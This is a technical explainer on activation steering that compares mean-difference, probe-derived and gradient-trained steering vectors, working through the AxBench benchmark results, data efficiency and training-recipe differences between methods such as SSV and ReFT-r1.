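# Trained versus mean-difference steering vectors: how well they steer and how much data they need

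## What is a steering vector, and how is one extracted or trained?

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a language model's internal activations while it generates text, in order to change what it writes. The effect ends when the vector is removed. Researchers have used steering vectors to make chat models more or less sycophantic, make them refuse more or less often, turn a negative review positive, and bring a chosen topic into every answer. This technique, called activation steering or activation engineering, is an alternative to prompting, which changes the model's input, and fine-tuning, which changes its weights.

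A steering vector can be extracted from a model's activations on example texts or trained by gradient descent on the model's outputs. Extraction takes less compute. Whether training is worth the extra compute depends on how well each kind of vector steers and how many examples each one needs.

### Where the vector goes

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Whatever a layer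 adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

A vector added from outside enters this sum on the same footing as a layer's own output, and every later layer can read it. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, writes the operation as

$$\Phi(h) = h + \alpha \cdot w$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at one token position, $w$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering factor, the multiplier that sets how hard the vector pushes. The operation is almost free at run time. For a typical model with 7 billion parameters and a stream 4,096 numbers wide, Wu puts the extra computation at about 0.0002% of a forward pass, that is, of one run of the model from input to output.

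Applying a steering vector means choosing a layer, a set of token positions and a number to multiply the vector by. The layer matters a lot. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tried every layer of two Llama 2 chat models. The effect was largest around layer 13 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. A vector taken from layer 13 also worked when applied at some other layers, in a few cases better, but its effect fell steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by then the model has already used the information, so changing it comes too late.

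Papers differ in the token positions where they add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every position after the user's prompt, whereas Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, add it only at some positions of the prompt. Adding the vector at every generated token limits how large it can be before the text becomes incoherent.

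A negative factor steers away from the behaviour, and too large a factor in either direction degrades the writing. Panickssery and colleagues saw this degradation both in GPT-4's ratings and when humans read the text. The norm of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially with depth, so a factor that suits one layer may be far too weak or too strong at another.

### One behaviour, three recipes

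Suppose we want a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge whenever it answers a question, an example Wu uses. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 72 contrastive pairs for each concept. The two answers in a pair respond to the same instruction, but only one expresses the concept. In this format, our data would be 72 answers that mention the bridge and 72 that don't. Suppose also that the model's residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide.

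The mean-difference vector is the average activation over the bridge answers minus the average over the others:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_L(x_i^{+}) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_L(x_i^{-})$$

Here $h_L(x)$ is the activation at layer $L$ on text $x$, taken at a single token or averaged over the answer, and $N$ is 72. Because the two texts in a pair share an instruction, subtraction cancels much of what they have in common, and averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of features specific to any one pair. Panickssery and colleagues used pairs that differed even less. Each pair was one multiple-choice question ending in either "A" or "B", and they read the activation at that letter. The letters themselves also affect the activations, so the target behaviour should be answer "A" about as often as answer "B".

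This recipe takes 144 forward passes, each of which can stop at layer $L$, and no backward passes. Nothing is optimized. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one GPU to make a vector, against ten minutes on two GPUs to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. (That second figure is for fine-tuning a model, and training a single vector is a smaller job.)

A probe-derived vector starts from the same 144 stored activations. A probe is a small classifier, here a logistic regression, that estimates the probability that an activation came from a bridge answer:

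$$p(\text{bridge} \mid h) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot h + b)$$

Fitting the classifier means choosing the weights $\theta$ and the offset $b$ so that the predicted labels match the true ones as closely as possible. The fitted $\theta$ is then used as the steering vector, and $b$ is discarded. Fitting adjusts 4,097 numbers and does not require running the language model again.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used this approach to look for truthfulness in LLaMA-7B. They fitted one probe to the output of each attention head (a component that moves information between token positions). The best head separated true from false answers with 83.3% accuracy on held-out data. They then shifted the outputs of the most accurate heads during generation, comparing two directions for the shift: the probe's weights and the line between the two class means, which is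 the mean-difference method. They also point out that adding $\theta$ is one gradient step on the activation towards a higher score from the probe. In the bridge case, this makes the classifier more confident that the bridge is there.

For a gradient-trained vector, one searches directly for the $v$ that makes the bridge answers probable:

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \log p\big(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t};\; h_L \leftarrow h_L + v\big)$$

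In this formula, $x_i$ is an instruction, $y_i$ is the bridge answer to it, $t$ runs over the tokens of that answer, and the arrow means that the model runs with $v$ added at layer $L$. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the procedure in its simplest form, which is to freeze all the model's weights, start the vector at zero, and minimize the next-token prediction loss on the completions. Each training step runs the model with the current $v$ added, computes the loss from the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens, backpropagates it to layer $L$, and adjusts the 4,096 numbers in $v$.

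The plain version of training uses only the 72 bridge answers and ignores the other 72. Among newer training objectives, BiPO and RePS also use contrasting answers, and ReFT-r1 adds a detection task. Each sweep through the data takes 72 forward and 72 backward passes, so ten sweeps, an arbitrary but ordinary number, take 720 of each. Training also requires choosing a learning rate and when to stop.

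| | Data for the bridge example | Runs of the language model | What the procedure fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference | 72 pairs | 144 forward | Nothing; two averages and a subtraction |
| Probe-derived | 72 pairs | 144 forward | A classifier that labels activations |
| Gradient-trained (plain) | 72 bridge answers | 720 forward and 720 backward, at ten sweeps | The vector itself, against the model's output |

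### Fitting activations and fitting outputs

Mean-difference extraction, probing and training all produce a vector of the same shape, which is applied in the same way. The first two fit the vector to activations recorded while the model reads finished texts, without testing how adding it changes what the model writes. They assume that a direction that indicates the bridge is present in a text will also make the model write about the bridge. Training doesn't need this assumption, because its loss depends on the steered model's output.

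This report groups the linear probe with the mean difference because the probe is fitted to activations and labels. Yang and colleagues list it with vectors trained on a language-modelling loss as a "directly optimized" method, which is a fair description of the procedure, since fitting a probe involves an optimizer.

Training a vector to fit example outputs can capture their incidental traits. If the 72 bridge answers happen to be short, cheerful or full of bullet points, a vector that produces those traits also lowers the loss. A contrastive method subtracts these traits out if the other 72 answers share them.

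Alex Turner, who worked on both steering papers above, made a more ambitious case for extraction in a 2023 Alignment Forum post. He argued that once a model has been trained to answer "A" to a multiple-choice question with probability near 1, the question provides no further training signal. Contrasting the activations after "A" with those after "B" still yields a vector, unless the model's internal state is identical in the two cases. The post reports a test on sycophancy in Llama 2 7B in which only layer 15 was fine-tuned. The fine-tuned model scored above 95% on held-out multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, Claude 2 rated 8% of the original model's answers as sycophantic, compared with 12.5% after fine-tuning and 22% with the extracted vector added.

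This is weak evidence for a general claim because it covers only one behaviour in one model. When steering toward less sycophancy, both methods also came so close to zero that the test could not distinguish them. The argument also depends on the answers being one letter long. With a full-length answer about the bridge, the loss has a whole passage of tokens to fit, and the signal takes much longer to run out. Within those limits, it still seems right to us that the two methods draw different information from the same examples.

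Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that fitting outputs cannot determine a unique direction, because large families of different vectors at a given layer produce indistinguishable behaviour. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, trained vectors to make GPT-2 reproduce a given sentence, starting from eight random points for each sentence. The eight results clustered together relative to the vectors for other sentences, but vectors within a cluster could still differ considerably. We would therefore be cautious about treating a trained vector as the model's own representation of a concept such as a bridge.

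### Origins of the methods, 2022 to 2024

The early experiments used small or old models. Subramani and colleagues trained a separate vector for each target sentence on a frozen GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Adding the vector in the middle layers recovered sentences of up to 128 tokens almost perfectly, but adding it at the embedding layer or just before the output mostly failed. To flip the sentiment of a review, they used a precursor of the mean-difference method, subtracting the mean of the trained vectors for 100 sentences of one sentiment from the mean for 100 sentences of the other.

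In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which produces a steering vector without optimization. It subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another, using a single pair such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds the scaled difference to the activations for a new prompt. When they added a wedding vector to GPT-2-XL at the best layer, more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method. Panickssery and colleagues (often cited as Rimsky and colleagues, 2024) then used hundreds of pairs instead of one to reduce noise, and tested the resulting vectors on seven behaviours in Llama 2.

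### Measuring effectiveness and data efficiency

Effectiveness has to count both the behaviour and the damage, since a model that answers every question with "bridge bridge bridge" has certainly been steered. Yang and colleagues follow AxBench, a 2025 benchmark from Stanford, and have a language model grade each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three scales: whether it expresses the concept ($C$), whether it addresses the instruction ($I$) and whether it is fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

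$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

with $O = 0$ if any grade is 0. An answer that is full of the bridge and fluent but only loosely on topic gets grades of 2, 1 and 2 and scores 1.5. One that is on topic and full of the bridge but unreadable scores 0. Effectiveness is then the average of $O$ over many instructions, at the steering factor that suits the method best. Yang and colleagues choose that factor on the same prompts they use for scoring and admit that this may flatter the results somewhat. They also track damage separately, as the drop from the unsteered model on tests of knowledge, mathematics, safety and so on.

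For data efficiency they ask how much of a method's gain survives when it gets fewer examples. If $\Delta O(n)$ is the improvement over the unsteered model with $n$ examples, the measure is in essence

$$E(n) = \frac{\Delta O(n)}{\Delta O(\text{full})}$$

The ratio makes methods comparable, but it can mislead without the absolute scores. A weak method that gains 0.2 from the full data and 0.2 from ten examples scores 100%. A strong method that gains 0.8 from the full data and 0.4 from ten examples scores only 50%, even though its gain from ten examples is twice as large.

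Another way to measure data needs is to check how many examples it takes for the vector to stop changing much. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors made from small samples with one made from a sample of 500, using cosine similarity (the closeness of two directions) and 25 random draws for each sample size. This check takes little compute and is informative for extracted vectors, which stabilise faster on behaviours that are easier to steer. But a vector can stabilise quickly on a direction that steers badly. And if Venkatesh and Kurapath are right, two trained vectors can point in different directions and steer equally well, so for trained vectors we would trust only scores on the model's output.

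Most researchers seem to expect a trade-off between how well a vector steers and how little data it needs. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that trained methods give strong control but are more complex to train, less interpretable and have more settings to tune. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, rate difference-based steering as efficient in both data and computation, and call the evidence on both mixed for steering by optimization. These ratings draw on papers that used different models, behaviours and judges. At least one result on data does not fit the expected trade-off. The post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that a vector trained on one example can work on many other inputs, for behaviours that include refusal.

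## What happened when the methods were scored on the same 500 concepts?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen steering methods, along with prompting and small fine-tunes, on two tests under one protocol. In the steering test, a method must get the model to work a concept into its answer to an unrelated request. In the detection test, it must tell texts that contain the concept from texts that don't.

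In steering, the trained direction ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the mean difference, but SSV, another trained vector, came last. In detection, the mean difference did as well as any method.

### The concepts and the training examples

Wu, Arora and colleagues used descriptions of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features as their concepts. SAEs are networks that learn without labels to split activations into many features. The public website Neuronpedia lists such features for Google's Gemma-2 models, each with a short description that a language model wrote. Typical descriptions are "terms related to online gambling and casinos" and "terms related to biochemical compounds and their effects".

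The benchmark has four settings: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, and layers 20 and 31 of the larger Gemma-2-9B. Each setting has its own list of 500 concepts, because the concepts come from an SAE specific to that layer. All methods within a setting are scored on the same concepts, but score differences between layers may partly reflect the different lists.

Each concept has 144 training examples, 72 with the concept and 72 without. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the positive examples by answering instructions and working the concept into its answers. The negative examples are the Gemma model's own answers to different instructions, whereas Yang and colleagues used pairs that shared an instruction. According to Stanford NLP's *AxBench* code repository, the data cost less than one cent per concept, or under $20 for all 2,000.

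Prompting uses the description of the concept instead of these examples. A language model turns that description into a prompt requesting the concept, sometimes with sample answers.

### Choosing a strength and scoring the answers

The steering test runs as follows for each concept:

1. Draw ten instructions at random from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of ordinary user requests.
2. Let the steered model answer at each of 14 steering factors, with at most 128 tokens per answer.
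3. Have GPT-4o-mini rate every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency.
4. Pick the factor with the best average on five of the instructions.
5. Report the average at that factor on the other five.

Choosing the factor thus takes 70 answers per concept, and the reported score is based on five. Over 500 concepts, each method has 2,500 scored answers in each setting. Choosing and scoring on separate instructions is better than using the same ones for both, because a factor chosen for a lucky result on the first five instructions doesn't carry that luck into its score on the other five.

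The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any scale makes it zero. In the paper's appendix, one sample answer produced by prompting got 1 for the concept and 2 for both the instruction and fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. Another, steered with SSV, also got 1 for the concept but 0 for both the instruction and fluency, for an overall score of 0.

Suppose a vector for online gambling leaves the answers unchanged at weak factors, so the concept rating is 0, and turns them to gibberish at strong ones, so the fluency rating is 0. At one factor in between, the five selection answers score 1.5, 0, 1, 0 and 0. Their average of 0.5 is the highest for any factor, so that factor is chosen. On the other five instructions, the answers at that factor score 0, 0, 1.5, 0 and 0, so the vector's score for gambling is their average, 0.3.

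Because the ratings are whole numbers, a single answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. If a method averages 0.24, between 12% of its answers (if each of those scored 2) and 24% (if each scored 1) scored above zero. An average below 1 mostly reflects how often an answer was rated above zero on all three scales.

### The scores

The table gives each method's average over the four settings. The detection figure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

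| Method | What it uses | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written request for the concept | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Trained low-rank edits to activations at four layers | 0.741 | not scored |
| LoRA | Trained low-rank changes to weights at four layers | 0.615 | not scored |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained to detect and steer together | 0.543 | 0.938 |
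| Mean difference | Difference of two average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | The SAE feature that the description belongs to | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE-A | The SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| LAT | Main axis of the differences between activations | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| PCA | Main axis of variation in the activations | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Probe | Weights of a linear classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |
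| SSV | One vector, trained on the model's output | 0.026 | 0.912 |

ReFT-r1 scored 2.3 times as high as the mean difference. Both apply one direction at one layer, so ReFT-r1 has no advantage in the form of the edit, unlike LoReFT and LoRA, which have more parameters and act on four layers. SSV also applies one direction at one layer and is trained by gradient descent, but it scored only about a ninth as high as the mean difference. Training by gradient descent is therefore not enough on its own to produce a strong vector.

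None of the single-direction methods steered reliably. By the argument above, at least 76% of the answers steered with the mean difference scored zero on at least one scale, at the factor that had done best for that concept. The figure is at least 45% for ReFT-r1 and at least 97% for SSV.

The large gaps are well outside sampling error. A score between 0 and 2 cannot have a standard deviation above 1, so the standard error of an average over 500 concepts cannot exceed about 0.045, even if the five answers for each concept carried no more information than one. The gap of 0.3 between ReFT-r1 and the mean difference is many times that. The gap of 0.007 between PCA and the probe is too small to rank them.

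Wu, Arora and colleagues found no significant difference in detection between the mean difference, the probe and ReFT-r1. Even SSV detected concepts well. The probe tied for best at detection but was second-worst at steering, presumably because it isn't trained to affect what the model writes. The paper describes the detection score inconsistently, as the highest score over a text's tokens in one passage and as the average in another.

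On Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and doesn't use the model's activations, reached an AUROC of 0.914. Most of these concepts can evidently be detected from the words in the text, so an AUROC above 0.9 is weaker evidence of a good internal direction than it sounds.

### Layer and model size

| Steering score | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
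|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

The mean difference's score fell 40% between layers 10 and 20 of the small model and 51% between layers 20 and 31 of the large one. ReFT-r1's score fell 20% and 36% over the same layers. Depth itself is a likelier cause than harder concepts at the deeper layers, because prompting, which does not act on any layer, scored almost the same on both layers' concept lists within each model. An effect of depth also fits what Panickssery and colleagues saw in Llama 2.

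The mean difference's score fell faster with depth than ReFT-r1's, so ReFT-r1's advantage grew from about 2 times at the earlier layers to 2.5 and 2.9 times at the later ones. At layer 31 of the larger model, the mean difference barely outscored the SAE, and that result alone would suggest that extraction hardly works. At layer 20 of the same model, though, it was half as strong as the trained direction.

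Prompting scored about 50% higher on the large model than on the small one, probably because larger models follow instructions better. The single-direction methods did not improve. ReFT-r1's average fell from 0.571 on the small model to 0.516 on the large one, or from four fifths of prompting's score to a little under half. If this pattern continues, steering vectors will fall further behind prompting on larger models, but two models are too few to show that it will.

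### Win rates and tuning

The paper also counts how often each method beats the plain SAE on individual concepts, but it gives two sets of win rates. The running text gives 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for the mean difference, while the table of win rates gives 81.8% and 58.7%. The leaderboard does not resolve the discrepancy, because its caption describes a win rate but the numbers under it are average steering scores. The table's figures are safer to quote because they appear beside the breakdown by setting. The methods rank in the same order either way.

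Win rates on this benchmark are also less precise than the averages. At most a quarter of the mean difference's answers score above zero, so it gets about one usable answer out of five per concept. Whether it beats the SAE on a given concept can therefore depend on a single rating.

Wu, Arora and colleagues chose training settings such as the learning rate by how well each method detected concepts, not by how well it steered. This hardly affects a mean-difference vector, which has little to tune apart from its layer and factor. A trained vector can depend heavily on the learning rate and the number of sweeps through the data, and the values that make it good at detecting concepts may not make it good at steering. SSV's low score is therefore a result for one training recipe with one set of settings.

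### What else separates the positive and negative examples

The recipe for the training data may also have held back the mean difference. Positive and negative examples differ in the concept, but they also differ in who wrote them and in which instructions they answer. If these influences simply add up in the activations, the mean difference for concept $k$ is

$$v_k = c_k + a + t_k$$

where $c_k$ is the shift that the concept causes, $a$ is the shift from Gemma's way of writing to GPT-4o-mini's, and $t_k$ is the shift from one set of instructions to the other. Only $c_k$ is wanted. Pairs that share an instruction would cancel $t_k$, but AxBench's data leave it in.

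Part of the push from steering with $v_k$ would then go towards imitating GPT-4o-mini and drifting towards the subject of the training instructions. A stronger push breaks the text whether or not its direction is useful, so this wasted part would make the text break down sooner. The detection test might not reveal the problem. To the extent that its texts were generated in the same way as the training data, a direction that recognises GPT-4o-mini's style will classify many of them correctly. This is an inference from how the data were made, and AxBench does not test it.

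Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) have since tested part of this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, by deliberately introducing a confound for ten AxBench concepts. They sorted the instructions into five topic groups and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group. From each set, they built a vector by subtracting the average over all concepts from the average for the target concept, a method closely related to the mean difference. It scored 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed mix.

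The geometry suggests why the skewed vector scored lower. Its cosine similarity with the direction of the planted topic was 0.849. A unit vector that close to the topic has a component of at most 0.53 in any direction perpendicular to it, which leaves less for the concept. When Xenos and colleagues used the topic labels to remove the topic direction from the skewed vector, the score rose back to 0.583.

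This shows that a mean-difference vector can pick up an irrelevant difference and lose nearly half its steering score as a result. However, the skew was deliberate and severe, and the test covers only topic. It doesn't show how large $t_k$ is in AxBench's ordinary data.

There is no such test for authorship, but another result from the same paper bears on it. Xenos and colleagues report that replacing the usual negatives with the average over all concepts improves the mean difference by itself. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples for every concept in AxBench, so its style should be present in both averages, and most of $a$ should cancel. We would expect this improvement if $a$ mattered, but also if any other trait common to all the positive examples mattered, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

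A trained vector also picks up these influences, because it learns to reproduce GPT-4o-mini's answers. A mean difference weights each unwanted part by how far it moves the activations, even if later layers ignore it, whereas training weights it by how much it helps to predict the answers. Learning the style also lowers a trained vector's score little on this benchmark, because GPT-4o-mini both wrote the examples and rates the answers. Whether it favours answers that resemble its own is another open question.

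A clean check would recompute the mean difference from pairs that share an instruction and an author. For each positive example, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, generated an ordinary answer to the same instruction, which gave them 72 pairs per concept with matching instructions. They used these pairs for a new training objective, but copied the mean-difference scores from the original table. The pairs would still differ in authorship if Gemma wrote the ordinary answers, as the repository's command for generating them suggests.

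The choice of concepts also limits the results. Nearly any answer can mention a casino, and few do so unprompted, so it is easy to produce one text with the concept and one without. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) reports testing a similar recipe, in which an outside model edits the steered model's own answer until it shows the behaviour. The recipe produced poor pairs for traits such as sycophancy and preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. When offered one chocolate cake today or two cakes in two days, the model never committed to the patient choice in the answer that was supposed to show patience. AxBench's ranking applies to bringing a topic into an answer, and its data recipe would need to change before the ranking could be extended to traits like these.

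### Scores added since the original paper

Other groups have since tested new methods in some or all of the same four settings. The scores below come from Wu, Yu and colleagues and from Stanford NLP's leaderboard as of April 2026.

| Steering score | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trained vector, retuned | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| BiPO vector | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
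| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| SAE, filtered features | – | – | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAELogits | – | – | – | 0.351 |
| HyperSteer | – | 0.742 | 1.091 | – |

The first row is a single vector that Wu, Yu and colleagues trained with the ordinary next-token loss, as for SSV. But they tuned it for steering, with 72 trial runs per method on a small development set, and varied the steering factor during training. It averaged 0.650, compared with 0.026 for SSV. Its score was 2.7 times that of the mean difference and also higher than that of ReFT-r1. The next-token loss can evidently produce a strong vector, so SSV's last place is not evidence against gradient training in general.

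Training can still go wrong after the same amount of tuning, as the BiPO row shows. BiPO, which trains a vector on preferred and rejected answers in both directions, averaged 0.192 and scored below the mean difference in three of the four settings. RePS, which also trains on pairs of answers, averaged 0.720 and has the best complete set of scores for a single vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues invented RePS, so they have a stake in the comparison with BiPO, and they picked the three concepts for tuning by looking at vectors that RePS had trained. The gap between the two methods is too large for that choice to explain much of it.

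Three runs that differed only in their random seed had best scores within 0.05 of one another, which gives a rough idea of the noise. RePS beat the plain trained vector by 0.093 and 0.104 at the earlier layers, about twice that spread, but by only 0.038 and 0.044 at the later layers, which is within it.

SAE scores have since improved without any new training. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) keeps only the features that have a clear effect on the model's output, and reports nearly three times the original SAE score on Gemma-2-9B. On the two settings it covers, the filtered SAE nearly ties with ReFT-r1, averaging 0.508 to ReFT-r1's 0.516. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, based on a re-test with its own choice of strengths and instructions.

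HyperSteer, a network that Sun and colleagues (2025) trained to produce steering vectors from a written description of the concept, has the highest average score on the leaderboard, 0.917, compared with 0.894 for prompting. The two averages cover different settings, because HyperSteer has scores for only two. Prompting averages 0.903 on those two, and the remaining difference of 0.014 is small enough to count as a tie. HyperSteer is still the first method on the list to match prompting by adding a vector, and it does so by training across many concepts at once.

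Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested larger models, Gemma-3-12B and 27B, on 100 concepts. They allowed answers of up to 768 tokens because they suspected that the original limit of 128 held back larger models in particular. On the 12B and 27B models respectively, the plain trained vector scored 1.219 and 1.228, RePS scored 1.230 and 1.269, and prompting scored 1.486 and 1.547. RePS reached 82% of prompting's score on the 27B model, a much higher share than ReFT-r1 reached on Gemma-2-9B. The researchers did not test mean difference on these models, so the benchmark still compares extracted and trained vectors only on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

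Extraction has improved too. Xenos and colleagues project the mean-difference vector onto directions along which examples of the target concept vary a lot and examples of other concepts vary little. This filtering takes one matrix decomposition and no gradient descent. In their tests on Gemma-2-9B, the ordinary mean difference scored 0.48, the filtered one 0.84, and prompting 1.03. They used a different judge, Qwen-2.5-32B, and a different layer, so the 0.84 is not comparable to the 0.892 of RePS. The gain within their own tests is a fair comparison, and it implies that the plain mean difference leaves much of the information in its examples unused. In a separate check, 23 people rated 296 of the answers and ranked the methods in the same order as the judge.

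Even small changes in protocol make scores incomparable. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares a trained shift of the activations with a LoRA on the 500 concepts of a Gemma-2-2B setting, using 64-token answers and separate test instructions for each concept. The paper explicitly warns that its scores are not leaderboard numbers.

Xenos and colleagues also scored their three models with no steering, which the leaderboard does not do. The unsteered models scored between 0.15 and 0.17, because an answer sometimes contains the concept by chance. The unsteered score under AxBench's own judge is probably lower, since SSV averaged 0.026 with 14 strengths to choose from, but nobody has measured it. If it were 0.16, the mean difference would have gained only 0.08 over no steering and ReFT-r1 would have gained 0.38, nearly five times as much. If it were zero, the ratio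 would be 2.3, as in the original table.

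## Why did one trained vector fail where another succeeded?

SSV and ReFT-r1 both use gradient descent to fit a single direction to a model's output, and both were trained on the same concepts at the same layers. In AxBench's steering test, SSV averaged 0.026 and ReFT-r1 averaged 0.543. The most likely reason is the size of the vector added to the model's activations during training, which was very small relative to the activations for SSV but scaled to them for ReFT-r1. Nobody has rerun SSV with only this changed, so the evidence is limited to the training recipes and to later vectors that scored well after researchers changed several things at once.

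### SSV and the size of its push

SSV is the plain gradient-trained vector. Wu, Arora and colleagues added this single vector $w$ at every token and trained it on only the 72 positive answers.

They gave every other learned direction in the benchmark a length of 1, but exempted SSV because a version of length 1 was hard to steer with. This may be because SSV adds $w$ itself to the activations during training, so a $w$ of length 1 moves them by a distance of only 1, while the activations at these layers probably have lengths in the hundreds. That estimate comes from later work by Wu, Yu and colleagues, who chose steering factors of 2 to 20 for training so that, multiplied by vector lengths of 20 to 30, they would roughly match the typical length of an activation. The midpoints of those ranges give 11 × 25 = 275.

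Without the constraint the vector can grow, but the training settings limited how far. SSV trained for 36 updates (three passes over 72 examples in batches of 6), with a learning rate that started at 0.01 and fell linearly. The optimizer, AdamW, rescales gradients so that each number in the vector moves by roughly the learning rate per update, whatever the gradient's size. Over 36 updates, each number can therefore move by about 0.18. Gemma-2-2B's stream is 2,304 numbers wide, so the vector can move at most about 0.18 × √2304 ≈ 9, or some 3% of the length of a typical activation.

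The test then applied the vector at quite different strengths. AxBench multiplies a vector by the steering factor times the vector's highest detection score on a set of evaluation texts, where a detection score is the dot product of an activation with the vector. Suppose a vector of length 1 has a highest score of 50. At a factor of 1, it gives a push of length 50. A vector of length 5 in the same direction has a highest score of 250, so its push has a length of 250 × 5 = 1,250. The push grows with the square of the vector's length, so even at a factor of 0.2, the smallest among the paper's sample answers, the longer vector gives a push of length 250.

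If Wu, Arora and colleagues applied this rule to SSV as they describe it, the vector may have been trained with pushes of up to 9 and then tested at strengths that were nearly all too large. SSV's one sample answer fits this explanation, as it was neither fluent nor on topic. But one answer is weak evidence, and the paper does not report the lengths of the trained SSV vectors.

### How ReFT-r1 sets its push

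ReFT-r1 computes the strength of its push from the text. It first gives each token $i$ a detection score, with negative values set to zero:

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$$

It then averages the $k$ highest scores in the text and adds the direction at every token with that average as the multiplier:

$$\Phi(h_i) = h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathrm{TopK}} a_j\Big)\, w$$

This example uses a model whose stream is two numbers wide, a direction $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ of length 1, and a text of five tokens.

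| Token | Activation | Dot product with $w$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | (5, 10) | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | (−5, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | (10, 10) | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | (0, 2.5) | 2 | 2 |

With $k = 2$, the top scores are 14 and 11, and their mean is 12.5. The push is 12.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7.5, 10). It is added to every token, including token 3, which moves from (−5, 0) to (2.5, 10). SSV with the same $w$ would add only (0.6, 0.8), so its push would be 12.5 times shorter.

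The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\sum_t \log p_\Phi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + \lambda \sum_{i \notin \mathrm{TopK}} |a_i|$$

The first part is the steered model's next-token loss. The second is an L1 penalty, which sums the scores outside the top $k$ to keep the direction from responding to every token. In the example those scores are 6, 0 and 2, so the penalty is 0.04 with $\lambda = 0.005$, one of the values Wu, Arora and colleagues tried.

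The paper describes the method as combining the objectives of a linear probe and a supervised steering vector, but the printed loss has no term that compares scores with labels. The direction becomes a detector indirectly, because it has to score highly on some tokens to steer strongly, and the penalty keeps its scores low on the rest.

At test time the model has not yet written its answer, so ReFT-r1 cannot average over it. It instead uses the same fixed multiplier as the mean difference, which is the factor times the highest detection score. This is close to how ReFT-r1 was trained. If the highest score on the evaluation texts were also 14, a factor of about 0.9 would reproduce the training push of 12.5. Its direction also has a length of 1, so the length cannot inflate the push as it can for SSV.

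### Evidence on the possible causes

Wu, Arora and colleagues suggested that learning detection and steering jointly may be the key to better steering, but they did not test this by removing the detector from ReFT-r1. Their ablations cover the unsupervised methods, mostly the SAEs.

A later result suggests that the detector was not the main cause. The retuned plain vector from Wu, Yu and colleagues has no detector, and it outscored ReFT-r1 in all four AxBench settings. But ReFT-r1 kept settings that its inventors had picked for detection, so a detector might still help if both methods had the same tuning.

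Wu, Yu and colleagues also tried making a trained vector's strength depend on the input, the other thing ReFT-r1 does in training. In one version an extra layer learned a multiplier for each token, and in another the model picked one of several preset multipliers. Neither gave a significant gain, and both made training and generation slower.

Missing negative examples are not the cause either. The retuned vector also learned from positive answers alone, as SSV did.

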